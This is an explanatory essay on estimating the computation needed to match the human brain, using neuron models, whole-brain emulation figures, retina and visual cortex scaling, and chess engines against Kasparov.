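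The multiplication treats every neuron as a large pyramidal cell, though most of the brain's neurons are much smaller cells in the cerebellum. However, it also leaves out learning, and the detailed simulation may omit things that matter in a real cell. Carlsmith considered the result interesting but not strong evidence for very high figures, partly because a smaller network might do the same job. Beniaguev and his co-authors also thought a smaller network might work. They described the size of their network as an upper bound on the neuron's complexity and published their data so that others could look for a smaller one.

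### The same neuron with a thousandth of the compute

*The Expressive Leaky Memory Neuron* (Spieler, Rahaman and colleagues, 2023) describes a model called the ELM neuron, which keeps about 20 numbers as its memory, each decaying at its own rate. Every millisecond, a small network with one hidden layer updates the memory using its current values and the incoming signals. A convolutional network carries no memory forward, so it has to recompute the effect of the recent past at each step.

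The ELM neuron passed the same accuracy threshold, 0.991, with about 53,000 parameters, compared with about 10 million for the convolutional network. A variant called Branch-ELM, which first adds up the signals from neighbouring synapses as if they lay on the same stretch of dendrite, passed it with 8,104. Spieler and colleagues also report a Branch-ELM with 5,329 parameters that scores 0.9915. Accuracy fell when they ignored which synapses were neighbours, so part of the saving came from using information about the cell's anatomy.

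In all these networks, each parameter is used in roughly one multiplication and one addition per millisecond. The Branch-ELM with 8,104 parameters therefore needs about 2×10^7 FLOP/s, and 10^11 copies would need 2×10^18 FLOP/s. The table lists compute estimates made this way for both ELM models alongside Carlsmith's estimates for other neuron models.

| Model of one neuron | FLOP/s per neuron | FLOP/s for 10^11 neurons |
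|---|---|---|
| Unit from an artificial neural network, updated every 10 milliseconds | 10^2 | 10^13 |
| Izhikevich's simplified spiking neuron | 10^4 | 10^15 |
| Hodgkin-Huxley model, which tracks ion currents at a single point | 10^6 | 10^17 |
| Branch-ELM | 2×10^7 | 2×10^18 |
| ELM | 10^8 | 10^19 |
| Seven-layer convolutional network | 2×10^10 | 2×10^21 |
| Detailed simulation of the pyramidal cell | 10^13 | 10^24 |

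The top three rows cover only whether the neuron fires, so modelling the signals that arrive at its synapses would take additional compute. The bottom row is a very rough estimate.

The last four rows all describe the same cell, but their compute figures differ by a factor of about 500,000. Each fitted network shows how much compute is enough to reproduce the cell's behaviour. That amount fell a thousandfold in three years because somebody found a better model, and it could fall again. The 2020 figure of 2×10^21 FLOP/s was correct for the network that produced it, but it gave little information about the minimum compute needed, even to copy this one neuron.

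ELSC's *In the Spotlight*, a page from the Hebrew University brain research centre where the original work was done, reports that simulating one cortical neuron required around 600 to 900 artificial ones. Seven layers of 128 units come to 896, near the top of that range. But the number depends on the choice of a convolutional network, and it doesn't measure what the neuron can do. Carlsmith draws an analogy with a hurricane, which may take a supercomputer to predict but couldn't be used to do the supercomputer's other work. Beniaguev and colleagues proposed testing a neuron's abilities directly by teaching a real pyramidal cell to recognise handwritten digits, though Christiano was very sceptical that a single cell could do this.

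Nobody knows how accurate the copy has to be, either. When Spieler and colleagues fitted an integrate-and-fire neuron to the same data, it scored 0.912, well short of the threshold. But the threshold is a convention for a good fit and wasn't based on any task an animal performs. The brain may tolerate a worse fit. In a large simulation by Izhikevich and Edelman, changing one spike out of millions completely reorganised the network's firing within half a second. Real brains keep working despite noise that shifts their spikes, so they probably don't depend on the exact time of each one.

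A good average score can also hide an important mistake. Stephen Baccus, a neuroscientist whom Carlsmith interviewed, gave the example of a model of vision that misses a tiger in the bushes. The obvious test would be to replace the neuron with the model and see whether the animal performs worse. But researchers don't know what most neurons do, so they compare the model's spikes with the neuron's instead.

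### Thirty neurons and one sine function

A programmer who knows what a group of neurons is for may not need to model any of them. In *Brain-inspired AGI and the "lifetime anchor"* (2021), Byrnes gives the example of central pattern generators, which are circuits in animals that produce rhythms. He imagines a simple one with about 30 neurons wired in a loop, so that a wave of activity travels round it forever. A program could simulate all 30 neurons and their connections, or it could use the single line y = sin(ωt + φ), where y is the output, t is the time, ω sets the speed of the rhythm and φ sets its starting point in the cycle.

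Based on the table above, simulating thirty Hodgkin-Huxley neurons takes about 4×10^7 FLOP/s. Computing a sine takes perhaps 20 FLOP, so a program that does it 1,000 times a second uses 2×10^4 FLOP/s, about 2,000 times less. If other parts of the system need each neuron's separate output, the program can compute 30 sines with different values of φ and still use 60 times less compute than the Hodgkin-Huxley model. Modelling each cell with the seven-layer convolutional network would take 30 million times as much compute as the single sine.

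Biologists have studied a real circuit about the size of Byrnes's hypothetical one. Its roughly 30 neurons, in the stomach of crabs and their relatives, produce the rhythms that drive the stomach muscles. Carlsmith reports that Hodgkin-Huxley models reproduce these rhythms well, and he suspects that a program could generate them without modelling neurons. In 2004, Prinz and colleagues simulated more than 20 million versions of a three-cell model of part of this circuit and found that very different synapse strengths and cell properties could produce nearly the same rhythm.

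Eve Marder, an expert on the circuit, pointed out that it can work in several modes, much as a person can walk slowly or quickly, and that some of its biological machinery smooths the change from one mode to another. Most computational models don't capture those changes. A program can speed up or slow down a sine function by changing ω, which takes almost no compute, but the programmer has to know when the real circuit would change speed and by how much. The sine is therefore an adequate replacement only for behaviour that somebody has noticed and described.

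Carlsmith also gives the example of a neuron that helps locusts jump away from approaching objects. Researchers think the electrical processes in its dendrites and cell body amount to taking a logarithm, multiplying and adding. If so, a program could do the same calculation in a few dozen FLOP without modelling the membrane.

These cases are probably easier to model than most of the brain. Biologists understand them because the circuits are small and have fairly obvious functions, and because researchers can record from them. Nobody can yet write a short formula for what a piece of human cortex does, and there may not be one.

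### From populations of cells to single molecules

For a whole brain, the most cited estimates of cost at different levels of detail come from Sandberg and Bostrom's 2008 roadmap for whole brain emulation. Carlsmith gives these figures from it:

| What the program models | FLOP/s for a human brain |
|---|---|
| Activity of populations of neurons | 10^15 |
| A network of spiking neurons | 10^18 |
| The metabolome (the small molecules that cells make and use) | 10^25 |
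| The states of protein complexes | 10^27 |
| The random behaviour of single molecules | 10^43 |

This kind of estimate multiplies the number of parts in the model by the FLOP needed to update each one and by the number of updates per second. A more detailed model needs more compute because it has more parts, and because smaller parts change faster and need more frequent updates. For the spiking network, Carlsmith tried 10^15 synapses, 10 FLOP per update and 1,000 updates per second. This gives 10^19 FLOP per second, ten times the roadmap's figure, so he treats all of the numbers as very rough.

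Every row of the table describes the same brain doing the same things. The figures differ because the modelling methods need different amounts of compute. Tracking molecules multiplies the figure by 10^28, but it doesn't change how much compute a task such as writing a computer program requires. If a method nearer the top of the table performed just as well, one at the bottom would waste nearly all of its compute.

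In an informal poll at a 2007 workshop on whole brain emulation, the consensus was that an emulation would need a level of detail between the spiking network and the metabolome. Simulating the brain at those levels would take 10^18 to 10^25 FLOP/s, a ten-million-fold range. Henry Markram, who led a large European project to simulate the brain, has suggested 10^18 FLOP/s for a very detailed simulation and 4×10^29 for one that follows molecules.

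### Estimates for a worm, a fly, a mouse and a human

The *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* updates the roadmap with newer data. It doesn't count a program as an emulation if the program only matches a brain's outputs. The report gives the example of a language model trained on someone's diary. The model may write like that person, but it will probably make up an answer when asked about a childhood memory that isn't in the diary.

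The report estimates that simulating a mouse neuron takes between 0.3 and 4 million FLOP/s, based on models that treat the cell as a single point or divide it into five compartments. Each neuron also needs 15 to 30 kilobytes of memory. A whole mouse brain would need about 10^14 FLOP/s and one to two terabytes of memory. The table applies the same per-neuron figures to the other three animals. This is only a rough guide, since most of a worm's neurons do not spike and human neurons tend to have more elaborate dendrites.

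| | Neurons | FLOP/s | Memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worm (*C. elegans*) | 300 | 10^8 to 10^9 | 5 to 9 megabytes |
| Fruit fly | 140,000 | 4×10^10 to 6×10^11 | 2 to 4 gigabytes |
| Mouse | 70 million | about 10^14 | 1 to 2 terabytes |
| Human | 86 billion | 3×10^16 to 3×10^17 | 1 to 3 petabytes |

One Blackwell Ultra, a recent Nvidia GPU, is fast enough to simulate a mouse brain but has only 288 gigabytes of memory, so the model would need four to seven of them. A model of the human brain would need several thousand just to fit in memory. Those GPUs would have to exchange spikes constantly, and the figures don't include that traffic. According to the report, memory and the links between chips, rather than processing speed, are the main hardware limits for mammals.

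### What the simulations have done

Compute is not what limits models of the worm, since a cheap laptop can supply 10^9 FLOP/s. Biologists have also had a map of the worm's wiring since 1986. Yet in 2020 Stephen Larson, who works on a worm simulation called OpenWorm, told Carlsmith that no model captured even half of what the worm's nervous system does.

OpenWorm began in 2011 and models the worm from its ion channels to its muscles. The simulated worm can crawl but, unlike real worms, it does not yet follow smells, seek out a preferred temperature or learn. A newer model, BAAIWorm, has reproduced the worm's zigzag movement and some of its simple responses to sensory input. In 2024, Simeon and colleagues instead trained neural networks on recordings from 284 worms. The networks could predict the worm's brain activity for up to about 20 seconds, but did not use these predictions to control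 a body.

The main thing missing is data. A wiring map shows which neurons touch, but not how strongly one affects another. Randi and colleagues stimulated neurons in the worm's head and measured the response in others, covering 23,433 pairs. The signals often didn't follow the map, and some travelled by chemicals released outside the synapses.

According to the *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025*, models based on the fruit fly's full wiring map have correctly predicted how neurons respond and which circuits control feeding and grooming. Models of the young zebrafish have reproduced how it holds its eyes steady and how it swims to keep up with a moving background. Each of these behaviours is a small part of what the animal can do.

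The largest simulations, run on big GPU clusters, approach the human brain in scale. They use simplified neurons, and the report describes them as tests of whether the hardware could run them. They could not have copied a person's wiring, because the largest piece of human brain mapped in enough detail is about one cubic millimetre, and researchers have fully checked only 104 of its neurons. In an earlier simulation of this kind, Izhikevich didn't have the 10,000 terabytes needed to store the strengths of the synapses, so his program regenerated the simulated brain's wiring at every time step. A network with invented wiring can produce brain-like patterns of activity, but there is no reason to expect it to read a sentence or add two numbers.

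Chris Eliasmith's simulations, by contrast, perform tasks such as recognising numbers and predicting the next number in a sequence. They use integrate-and-fire neurons, updated every millisecond. These simple neurons were enough because Eliasmith designed the network around the tasks. So we can infer very little about a simulation's abilities from its size or the FLOP/s it uses.

### Two defaults about detail

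No experiment has settled how much detail a working model of the brain needs, so neuroscientists rely on default assumptions. Some start with simple models and add detail only when those fail, while others assume that biological detail matters until someone shows that it doesn't. Carlsmith found both attitudes among the experts he consulted. Several admitted that such views, sometimes including their own, come partly from gut feeling, training, or wanting their own research to matter.

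Anthony Zador thinks a simple model, integrate-and-fire or something like it, is enough to capture what a neuron contributes to the brain's information processing. Carlsmith has the impression that many computational neuroscientists with a view on the question would agree that even the Hodgkin-Huxley model is more detailed than the brain's tasks require. Artificial neural networks support this view, since they perform very complex tasks with units far simpler than any biological neuron.

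Another argument, which Carlsmith credits to Dario Amodei, then an adviser to the project, is that the tree shape of dendrites limits how much compute they add. If a neuron adds up 1,000 inputs at one FLOP each and then applies a threshold-like function that takes 10 FLOP, the total is 1,010 FLOP. If it also has ten dendritic branches, each of which adds up 100 of the inputs and applies its own such function before passing the result on, the total rises only to 1,120. Because dendrites form a tree, there can't be more of these extra steps than there are inputs, so the compute can rise by a factor of 11 at most. The Branch-ELM result fits this argument fairly well, since simply adding up the signals within each branch lost almost no accuracy. But the argument depends on the program updating every input at every time step. If the program instead processes an input only when a spike arrives,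 as in the count of spikes at synapses, constantly updating the branches could raise the compute by a factor of 100 or more.

By contrast, Erik De Schutter, who builds detailed models of neurons, told Carlsmith that many common simplifications have no solid scientific basis and are just how the field does things. He argued that evolution works by adding complexity and that there are good reasons for the complexity it has added. Other experts argued instead that the first neurons did something very simple and human neurons don't look very different, so evolution probably combined simple parts in new ways. Larson's doubts about simple models came from his work on the worm. He also warned that the successes of simple models may be misleading, because researchers hear less about the parts of the nervous system where such models have failed.

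Starting with a simple system makes more sense when the goal is a machine that does a brain's tasks. Engineers can test the system on the task and add to it if it falls short, without having to show that the missing biology was unimportant. Carlsmith similarly argues that being unable to rule out a high estimate is not a reason to make it the best guess. The case for keeping the biological detail is stronger for an emulation meant to preserve one person's memories, because a mistake might be hard to notice.

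The *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* proposes experiments to find out which details a faithful model can leave out. Researchers would start by measuring the wiring, molecules and activity of the same individual worms, flies and young zebrafish. For the worm, the project would take about a billion FLOP/s and a large amount of data that nobody has yet collected.

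## The retina and visual cortex as yardsticks for the whole brain

Carlsmith's functional method estimates the compute needed to match the brain, and it doesn't require a model of the brain's cells. It takes the compute a machine uses for a job that some part of the brain also does, such as finding edges in an image, and divides it by that part's share of the brain. If a program using 10^9 FLOP/s could replace a thousandth of the brain, matching the whole brain would need 10^12 FLOP/s.

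### Moravec's retina calculation

In the best-known example, the robotics researcher Hans Moravec used the retina, the thin sheet of nerve tissue at the back of the eye. Neuroscientists understand the retina unusually well, and robot vision programs did similar work. *Peek at 1998 Moravec book, Chapter 3* (Moravec, 1998) describes how light-sensitive cells pass signals through several kinds of intermediate cell to about a million ganglion cells, whose axons form the optic nerve. Each axon carries a signal about differences in brightness in one small patch of the image, either between neighbouring points, which indicate edges, or between one moment and the next, which indicate motion.

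His calculation has four steps:

1. The retina makes about a million edge or motion detections per image, one for each axon.
2. A robot vision program needs about 100 instructions for each detection, or 10^8 per image.
3. The retina processes about ten images per second, so matching it takes 10^9 instructions per second.
4. The brain has about 100,000 times the volume of the retina, so matching the brain takes 10^14 instructions per second.

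People stop seeing separate frames at roughly ten images per second. Moravec acknowledged that people can notice flicker at up to about 50 flashes per second, and using that rate would multiply the result by five.

The last step, scaling from the retina to the whole brain, affects the estimate much more. In the 1980s Moravec scaled by the number of neurons and got 10^13 instructions per second. He explains in *Robot Predictions Evolution* (2004) that he switched to volume because neurons elsewhere in the brain tend to be much larger than those in the retina. With 10^8 neurons in the retina and 10^11 in the brain, his figures allow 10 instructions per second for a retinal neuron and 1,000 for an average brain neuron. Scaling by volume therefore assumes that an average brain neuron does 100 times as much work as a retinal one.

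Moravec said that even 1,000 instructions per second is probably too few to simulate a neuron. He intended the figure for efficient programs that reproduce what groups of about a thousand neurons do together, as a sine function can replace a ring of 30 cells.

### Why later models of the retina cost more

Besides detecting edges and motion, the retina can anticipate where a moving object is going, signal that an expected flash did not appear, and adjust to a very wide range of light levels. A program that reproduced everything the retina sends to the brain would cover these functions too, so researchers have trained neural networks to predict the spikes of individual ganglion cells. *Deep Learning Models of the Retinal Response to Natural Scenes* (2017) reports that convolutional networks did this markedly better than the simpler standard models, with errors nearly as small as the cells'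 own variation between showings of the same scene.

Maheswaranathan and colleagues fitted a three-layer network of this kind to salamander ganglion cells. *From deep learning to mechanistic understanding in neuroscience* (2019) gives the filter sizes needed to calculate its running compute. The input is a video of 50 by 50 pixels. At each step, the first layer slides eight filters over the image, each covering 15 by 15 pixels and the last 40 frames, which takes 93 million multiplications. The second layer takes another 5 million, and the last layer about 5,400 for each ganglion cell. With as many additions as multiplications, and 100 steps per second, the total is about 2×10^10 FLOP/s.

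The compute needed per cell depends on how many cells share the network's first two layers. Experiments typically record 5 to 15 cells, which works out at about 2×10^9 FLOP/s per cell, or 2×10^15 for a retina with a million ganglion cells. Carlsmith instead supposes that one network could serve 2,500 cells, which would reduce the compute to 10^7 FLOP/s per cell, or 10^13 for the retina. He also estimates about 10^8 FLOP/s per cell, or 10^14 for the retina, for a recurrent network (one that carries a memory from step to step) that Batty and colleagues fitted to primate cells in 2017.

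Moravec allowed 1,000 instructions per second for each ganglion cell, so the salamander network uses 10,000 times as much. A factor of ten comes from running 100 steps per second instead of Moravec's ten. The remaining factor of 1,000 comes from the work done at each step, since both networks use about 10^5 FLOP per cell and Moravec allowed 100 instructions.

Some of this extra compute may go into functions that Moravec left out, but some of it is probably wasted. The salamander network reprocesses the last 0.4 seconds of film at every step, and researchers chose its size to get good predictions rather than to find the smallest network that would work. Carlsmith points out that image-labelling programs use about the same compute. One of them takes in 150,000 numbers per image, 60 times as many as the salamander network, and labels ten images a second with 10^10 FLOP/s. It presumably has to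 detect edges along the way. Predicting a cell's exact spikes may therefore take much more compute than performing the cell's function.

Carlsmith scales all three retina estimates up to the whole brain in several ways:

| Basis for scaling | Brain compared with retina | Moravec (calculations per second) | Salamander network (FLOP/s) | Primate network (FLOP/s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neurons | 10^3 to 10^4 | 10^12 to 10^13 | 10^16 to 10^17 | 10^17 to 10^18 |
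| Energy use | 4×10^3 | 4×10^12 | 4×10^16 | 4×10^17 |
| Mass or volume | 4×10^3 to 10^5 | 4×10^12 to 10^14 | 4×10^16 to 10^18 | 4×10^17 to 10^19 |
| Synapses | 10^5 to 10^6 | 10^14 to 10^15 | 10^18 to 10^19 | 10^19 to 10^20 |

The range for mass is wide partly because sources disagree about what a retina weighs. Moravec used 0.02 grams and Sarpeshkar used 0.4 grams. Carlsmith takes the two network columns as weak evidence that matching the brain requires more compute than his spike count suggests, but he says he doesn't have a clear idea how such networks would scale even to a whole retina.

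### A worked example from the visual cortex

The visual cortex, at the back of the brain, processes signals from the retina, starting in an area called V1. The machine for comparison is an image classifier.

EfficientNet-B2, an image classifier designed to use little compute, needs about 10^9 FLOP per image. It chooses from 1,000 labels, and its top five guesses include the right one about 95% of the time. One person who took the same test scored 94.9%. People can recognise about ten images per second, so running the classifier at that speed takes about 10^10 FLOP/s.

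*Estimating Brain-Equivalent Compute from Image Recognition Algorithms*, a blog post, estimates that the primary visual cortex (V1) has 280 million of the brain's 86 billion neurons, or about one in 307. If an image classifier using 10^10 FLOP/s does everything V1 does, and the rest of the brain needs as much compute per neuron, matching the whole brain would take 307 × 10^10, or about 3×10^12, FLOP/s.

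The table shows what happens to that result when one assumption changes and the others stay the same.

| Changed assumption | FLOP/s for the whole brain |
|---|---|
| None | 3×10^12 |
| People recognise one image per second, not ten | 3×10^11 |
| V1 has 3 billion neurons, as counts in chimpanzees suggest it might | 3×10^11 |
| V1 is 1% of the brain, its share by volume | 10^12 |
| The input grows to a million values, one for each fibre of the optic nerve | 2×10^13 |
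| Classifying images is only 1% of what V1 does | 3×10^14 |
| The machine is EfficientDet-D7, which also locates the objects | 9×10^14 |
| The machine is CoAtNet-7, a much larger classifier | 8×10^15 |

Changing two assumptions at once can take the result as low as 3×10^10 or as high as 8×10^17. The blog post uses CoAtNet-7 and gets 8×10^15. This estimate covers only the compute for running a system, not training it. Training CoAtNet-7 took 2×10^23 FLOP, enough to run it at ten images per second for about 240 years.

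Carlsmith makes the uncertain parts explicit with two extra numbers. One is the share of the visual cortex's capacity used to classify images, and the other is how much more compute the classifier would need to be as good as a person. He says he made up the values he uses for both. His middle case uses 1% and a factor of 100, which gives 10^15 to 10^16 FLOP/s. More extreme values give results from 10^13 to 3×10^17 FLOP/s.

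The 10^10 FLOP/s in the worked example is the compute needed for one function, using the methods known when the classifier was built. Scaling it up extends that figure to everything else the brain does, including things nobody had yet programmed. So the estimate for the brain isn't a minimum, and it changes whenever somebody writes a better program. Using the older ResNet-152 instead of EfficientNet-B2 would make it ten times higher.

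### Drexler's comparison

Eric Drexler applied the method to several tasks in *Reframing Superintelligence*, a 2019 report from the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford. For each task, he took the compute an AI system needs to work at human speed. He then guessed what share of the brain's activity a person uses for an equivalent task.

| Task and system | Machine's FLOP/s | Guessed share of brain activity | Implied FLOP/s for the brain |
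|---|---|---|---|
| Recognising images (Inception) | 10^10 | 0.1% | 10^13 |
| Transcribing speech (Deep Speech 2) | 10^9 | 0.1% | 10^12 |
| Translating a sentence per second (Google's system) | 10^11 | 1% | 10^13 |

Drexler added Moravec's retina estimate of 10^14 FLOP/s as a cross-check, but thought the figure should probably be below 10^13, because a retina in use is likely to be more active than the same volume of typical brain tissue. All four figures are below 10^15 FLOP/s. He concluded that a machine running at that speed probably equals or exceeds the brain's raw capacity.

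This conclusion would be wrong only if Drexler's guesses about how much of the brain each task uses were far too high. For image recognition to imply 10^15 FLOP/s, the classifier's work would have to correspond to a hundred-thousandth of the brain's activity, or about a ten-thousandth of the visual cortex's. For speech, the share of the brain's activity would have to be a millionth. Drexler finds it implausible that such substantial tasks would all use so little of the brain.

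Carlsmith starts from the same 10^10 FLOP/s for images but gets higher figures, mainly because he allows for what the classifier can't do. He also doubts that the share has a clear meaning, and compares guessing it to asking what fraction of a horse's legs a wheelbarrow automates. It isn't clear that this question has an answer, even if someone insists that it must be at least a millionth.

Drexler separately estimated that a machine running at 10^15 FLOP/s could train the image and speech systems in hours and the translation system in weeks. He counted this in favour of such machines because a developer can train a system once and then run many copies.

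### Labelling photographs and seeing

If a machine does only part of the retina's job, its compute is too low a starting point for estimating the whole brain's. *Retinal processing of natural scenes* (2025), a review, describes deep networks as the most successful models of how retinal cells respond. Two layers are often enough for still images, but moving natural scenes seem to need at least three. *Causal Interpretation of Neural Network Computations with Contribution Decomposition* (2026) uses networks with three layers and eight artificial cell types in each of the first two, the same basic design as the 2019 salamander network. If the films and filters are also the same size as in the 2019 work, each network needs about 2×10^10 FLOP/s.

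The 2026 networks predict between 4 and 17 recorded cells each, whereas a human retina has a million ganglion cells. Experiments with a fixed set of scenes also cover only some of the light and contrast levels that an eye encounters. These results are good evidence of how much compute is enough to predict a few cells in the laboratory, but much weaker evidence of how much a replacement for the whole retina would need.

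By 2020, it was already clear that image classifiers needed more compute to match human vision more fully. When researchers tested leading systems on ObjectNet, a set of photographs designed to remove the biases of the usual collections, performance fell by 40 to 45%. A larger classifier called BiT-L then got the right label into its top five guesses on ObjectNet 80% of the time, but it needed about 100 times the compute of EfficientNet-B2. Carlsmith takes the factor of 100 in his middle case from this comparison. A later system might do as well with less compute, and an estimate made today with his method would have to use that system's figure.

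People also do much more with an image than choose from 1,000 labels. They can probably tell apart more than 10,000 kinds of object, recognize particular ones such as their own mug, and see where things are in space and what is about to happen. But in one experiment that showed each picture for a fifth of a second, neural networks beat people by more than five percentage points on ordinary images, while people generally did better on images the researchers had altered.

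The choice of visual task can affect a compute estimate as much as how well the machine performs the task. In *When will computer hardware match the human brain?* (1998), Moravec reports that tracking a white line took about 10^6 instructions per second, following a road about 10^8, and finding three-dimensional objects in clutter around 10^10.

### Other work in the same tissue

The retina does little besides process images, so a vision program's compute can reasonably be compared with that of the whole retina. The primary visual cortex (V1) is a worse comparison because it does more than process images. In mice, movement affects the activity of the same V1 neurons that respond to pictures. When mice ran along a virtual corridor with identical landmarks in two places, V1 responded differently depending on where the mouse thought it was. In people, V1 fills in missing steps of an interrupted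 motion.

Recordings from monkeys give a rough idea of how much of V1's activity an image classifier accounts for. Cadena and colleagues measured 307 neurons in V1. The image shown explained more than 15% of the variation in spiking in only about half of them. In that half, it explained about 28% on average, and a network trained to classify images could predict about half of that. Multiplying these figures (0.5 × 0.28 × 0.5) gives 7%. If 7% of V1's work went to classification, the estimate in the worked example would rise from 3×10^12 to about 4×10^13 FLOP/s.

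The share of neural activity that a classifier can predict may differ from the share of computation that classification takes, because a signal that is easy to predict can take a lot of computing to produce, and vice versa. Carlsmith uses such results only to argue that the overlap is large enough to notice.

### How typical the sample is

Nobody knows how well the retina represents the rest of the brain. Its circuits have fewer connections than the cortex and less feedback, and they probably change less with experience. If learning takes a lot of compute, scaling up from the retina will miss most of it. Moravec argued that scaling up would instead overestimate the brain's compute, because sight is so important to survival that evolution may have packed more computation into the retina than into most nerve tissue. Several retina specialists told Carlsmith that they were fairly sympathetic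 to scaling up from the retina.

V1 is part of the cortex, so it should be a better guide to the cortex than the retina is. But about 80% of the brain's neurons are in the cerebellum, which has only around a tenth of the brain's mass and uses less than a tenth of the brain's energy. Scaling from V1 by neuron count therefore assigns about 80% of the total compute to the cerebellum. Scaling to the cortex alone, with its 16 billion neurons, would reduce the estimate in the worked example to about 6×10^11 FLOP/s.

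Most of these comparisons also come from vision and hearing. Drexler's translation example is closer to the work forecasters usually care about, but he limited it to vocabulary, grammar and idiom, excluding any broader understanding of the text.

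## Chess: how little compute matches a grandmaster

A chess program and a person do the same task, choosing a move in a given position, so the results of their games show which plays better. An image classifier does only part of the visual cortex's work, so comparing those two requires guesses about the rest. Elo ratings put chess results on a scale. A player rated d points above an opponent should score 1/(1 + 10^(−d/400)) of the available game points, which is 64% for a lead of 100 and 91% for a lead of 400. A typical grandmaster is rated about 2500, and Garry Kasparov, then the world champion, was rated about 2860 in 1997.

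### Deep Blue

In May 1997, Kasparov lost a six-game match to Deep Blue, an IBM supercomputer. Deep Blue chose its moves by search. It tried each legal move, each reply, and so on to some depth, scored the resulting positions, and worked backwards, assuming each player would choose their best move. Hsu (1999), in *IBM's Deep Blue Chess Grandmaster Chips*, describes the 480 custom chips that did most of the computation. Thirty ordinary processors searched the first eight turns, and the chips searched about four more.

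In 1997, Deep Blue examined about 200 million positions per second. Hsu estimated that an ordinary processor would need up to 40,000 instructions for each position, or up to 8×10^12 instructions per second to match the machine. At three minutes per move, that is 36 billion positions and up to about 10^15 instructions per move. The rate per second is close to the low end of Carlsmith's estimate of 10^13 to 10^15 spikes at synapses per second in the brain, but it doesn't establish the minimum that world-class chess requires.

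An earlier version of Deep Blue was fast but still lost to Kasparov in 1996, after he found its weaknesses. Hsu's team could have made the next version two to four times faster with more software work, but they spent the time improving its chess knowledge instead.

### New software on old machines

In a 2020 post on the forum LessWrong, Hippke asked how slow a computer could be and still play at Kasparov's level with modern software. He wanted to measure "hardware overhang", which is when computers are already fast enough for a task but nobody has written a good enough program.

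He repeated the experiment in *A closer look at chess scalings (into the past)* (2021) with Stockfish 8, a free program from 2016 that does not use a neural network. A public list rates it at 3302 when it examines about 17.5 million positions per move. Hippke made it play against a copy of itself with half the thinking time, measured how many rating points the copy lost, and kept halving. The last column below converts his results to the pace of the Kasparov match.

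| Positions per move | Elo | Positions per second, at three minutes per move |
|---|---|---|
| 17,500,000 | 3302 | 97,000 |
| 1,090,000 | 3205 | 6,100 |
| 137,000 | 2977 | 760 |
| 68,000 | 2802 | 380 |
| 17,000 | 2439 | 95 |
| 4,300 | 1903 | 24 |

Interpolation puts Stockfish 8 at Kasparov's rating of 2860 when it examines about 86,000 positions per move, less than 1/400,000 of the number Deep Blue examined. A separate test with more than 110,000 games, *Stockfish and Lc0, test at different number of nodes*, also found that fewer than 100,000 positions per move were enough to match a top human.

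In the first version of his experiment, Hippke identified the earliest suitable desktop computer as a 100 MHz 486 from 1994. In the second, he chose a PC from 1997, which he thought was closer to reality. But his own figures suggest that an even earlier machine would have been enough. At three minutes per move, the pace of the Kasparov match, searching 86,000 positions takes only 480 per second, and he cites a speed of 1,000 per second for a 33 MHz 386 from 1989. At that pace, the 386 would play at a rating of about 3000. The 1997 date is about right only if the program gets one second per move.

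That result assumes that the program would run well on such an old machine. It would need recompiling for the older processor, and a PC from 1989 had far less memory than modern tests allow. Hippke found that memory makes a difference of only a few Elo points for Stockfish.

A later test used even fewer positions. Chess Engines Diary's *Can a phone beat Magnus Carlsen at chess?* (2025) reports that a player called EvilNalu ran Stockfish 17.1 on a Raspberry Pi Zero, a small computer with roughly the processor of a fifteen-year-old budget phone. Stockfish was still far too strong at normal speed, so he slowed the processor and gave the program a thirtieth of its opponent's time. This simulated a machine that examines 50 positions per second in a long game. Stockfish scored 36 out of 100 against an old engine whose rating he estimated at 2850, which implies a rating of about 2750 for Stockfish.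 With twice the time, it reached about 2900.

Matching Kasparov would then take about 15,000 positions per move. But the newer program spends about three times as long on each position, so the total compute falls by only about half compared with Stockfish 8. On modern hardware the improvement is much larger. In *Benchmarking an old chess engine on new hardware*, Hippke found that Stockfish 3, from 2013, needs 32 times the compute to match Stockfish 13, from 2021. The Stockfish developers say that version 17 can analyse games at least six times faster than version 14 at roughly the same quality.

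### Do engine ratings apply to humans?

The slowed-down programs in these tests played only other programs, so their ratings could overstate how well a slow Stockfish would play against humans. The Stockfish developers call rating their engine on a human scale almost impossible, because the gap between it and human players is now so large. If the ratings are 200 points too high, Stockfish would need about 370,000 positions per move to match Kasparov, or 2,000 per second, which is the speed listed on one chess programmers' forum for a 33 MHz 486.

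Kaufman (2020), in *what is the oldest hardware when engines at GM level?*, recalls entering a program called Rexchess in a blitz tournament around 1990, running on a 25 MHz 486. He believes it scored at least evenly against grandmasters rated in the 2500s. Blitz gives each player about five minutes for the whole game, which helps computers because people make more mistakes when rushed. Kaufman thinks programs didn't match grandmasters in slow games until the mid-1990s.

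### The brain's count for the same move

In three minutes, a brain transmits 2×10^15 to 2×10^17 spikes across its synapses. The 386 runs 33 million cycles and examines 1,000 positions each second, so each position takes about 33,000 cycles. At that rate, Stockfish 8 needs about 3×10^9 cycles to choose a move at Kasparov's level. The brain's spike count is 600,000 to 60 million times larger.

This ratio counts one spike at a synapse and one processor cycle as an operation each, and it includes the whole brain. If only 1% of the brain's activity goes into choosing a move, the ratio falls to between 6,000 and 600,000. Rexchess gives a similar result using only games against people. Its processor ran at 2.5×10^7 cycles per second, and the whole brain performs 400,000 to 40 million times as many operations per second.

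The ratio for Deep Blue was between about 1 and 100. Neither the number of operations the brain performs nor the task has changed since 1997. Deep Blue's compute was enough to beat Kasparov, but it turned out to be a poor estimate of how much a better program would need.

### Where the saving comes from

One source is a shortcut called alpha-beta search, which Deep Blue also used. If a move loses the queen to one reply, the program doesn't need to examine the other replies. If the program guesses well which moves to try first, the shortcut reduces the number of positions it has to examine to roughly the square root. Without it, Deep Blue would have had to examine more than 10^21 positions to search as deeply as it did with 36 billion.

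Later programs became much more selective, searching most moves shallowly and searching deeply only where the game seems likely to be decided. Most of the fall from billions of positions to tens of thousands came from this selectivity and better scoring rules, before Stockfish used neural networks.

Stockfish now scores positions with a small network. SPEC's *706.stockfish_r*, a description of a processor benchmark based on the engine, explains why running the network takes little compute. One move changes only a few squares, so the program can update the network's large first layer without recomputing all of it. The program calculates only the small later layers in full, and most of the arithmetic uses low-precision whole numbers.

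Searching like this suits a processor much better than a brain. Neurons take around a millisecond to fire, so a brain could not examine 480 positions a second when each one requires thousands of operations in sequence. A grandmaster has to rely more on recognising what matters in a position.

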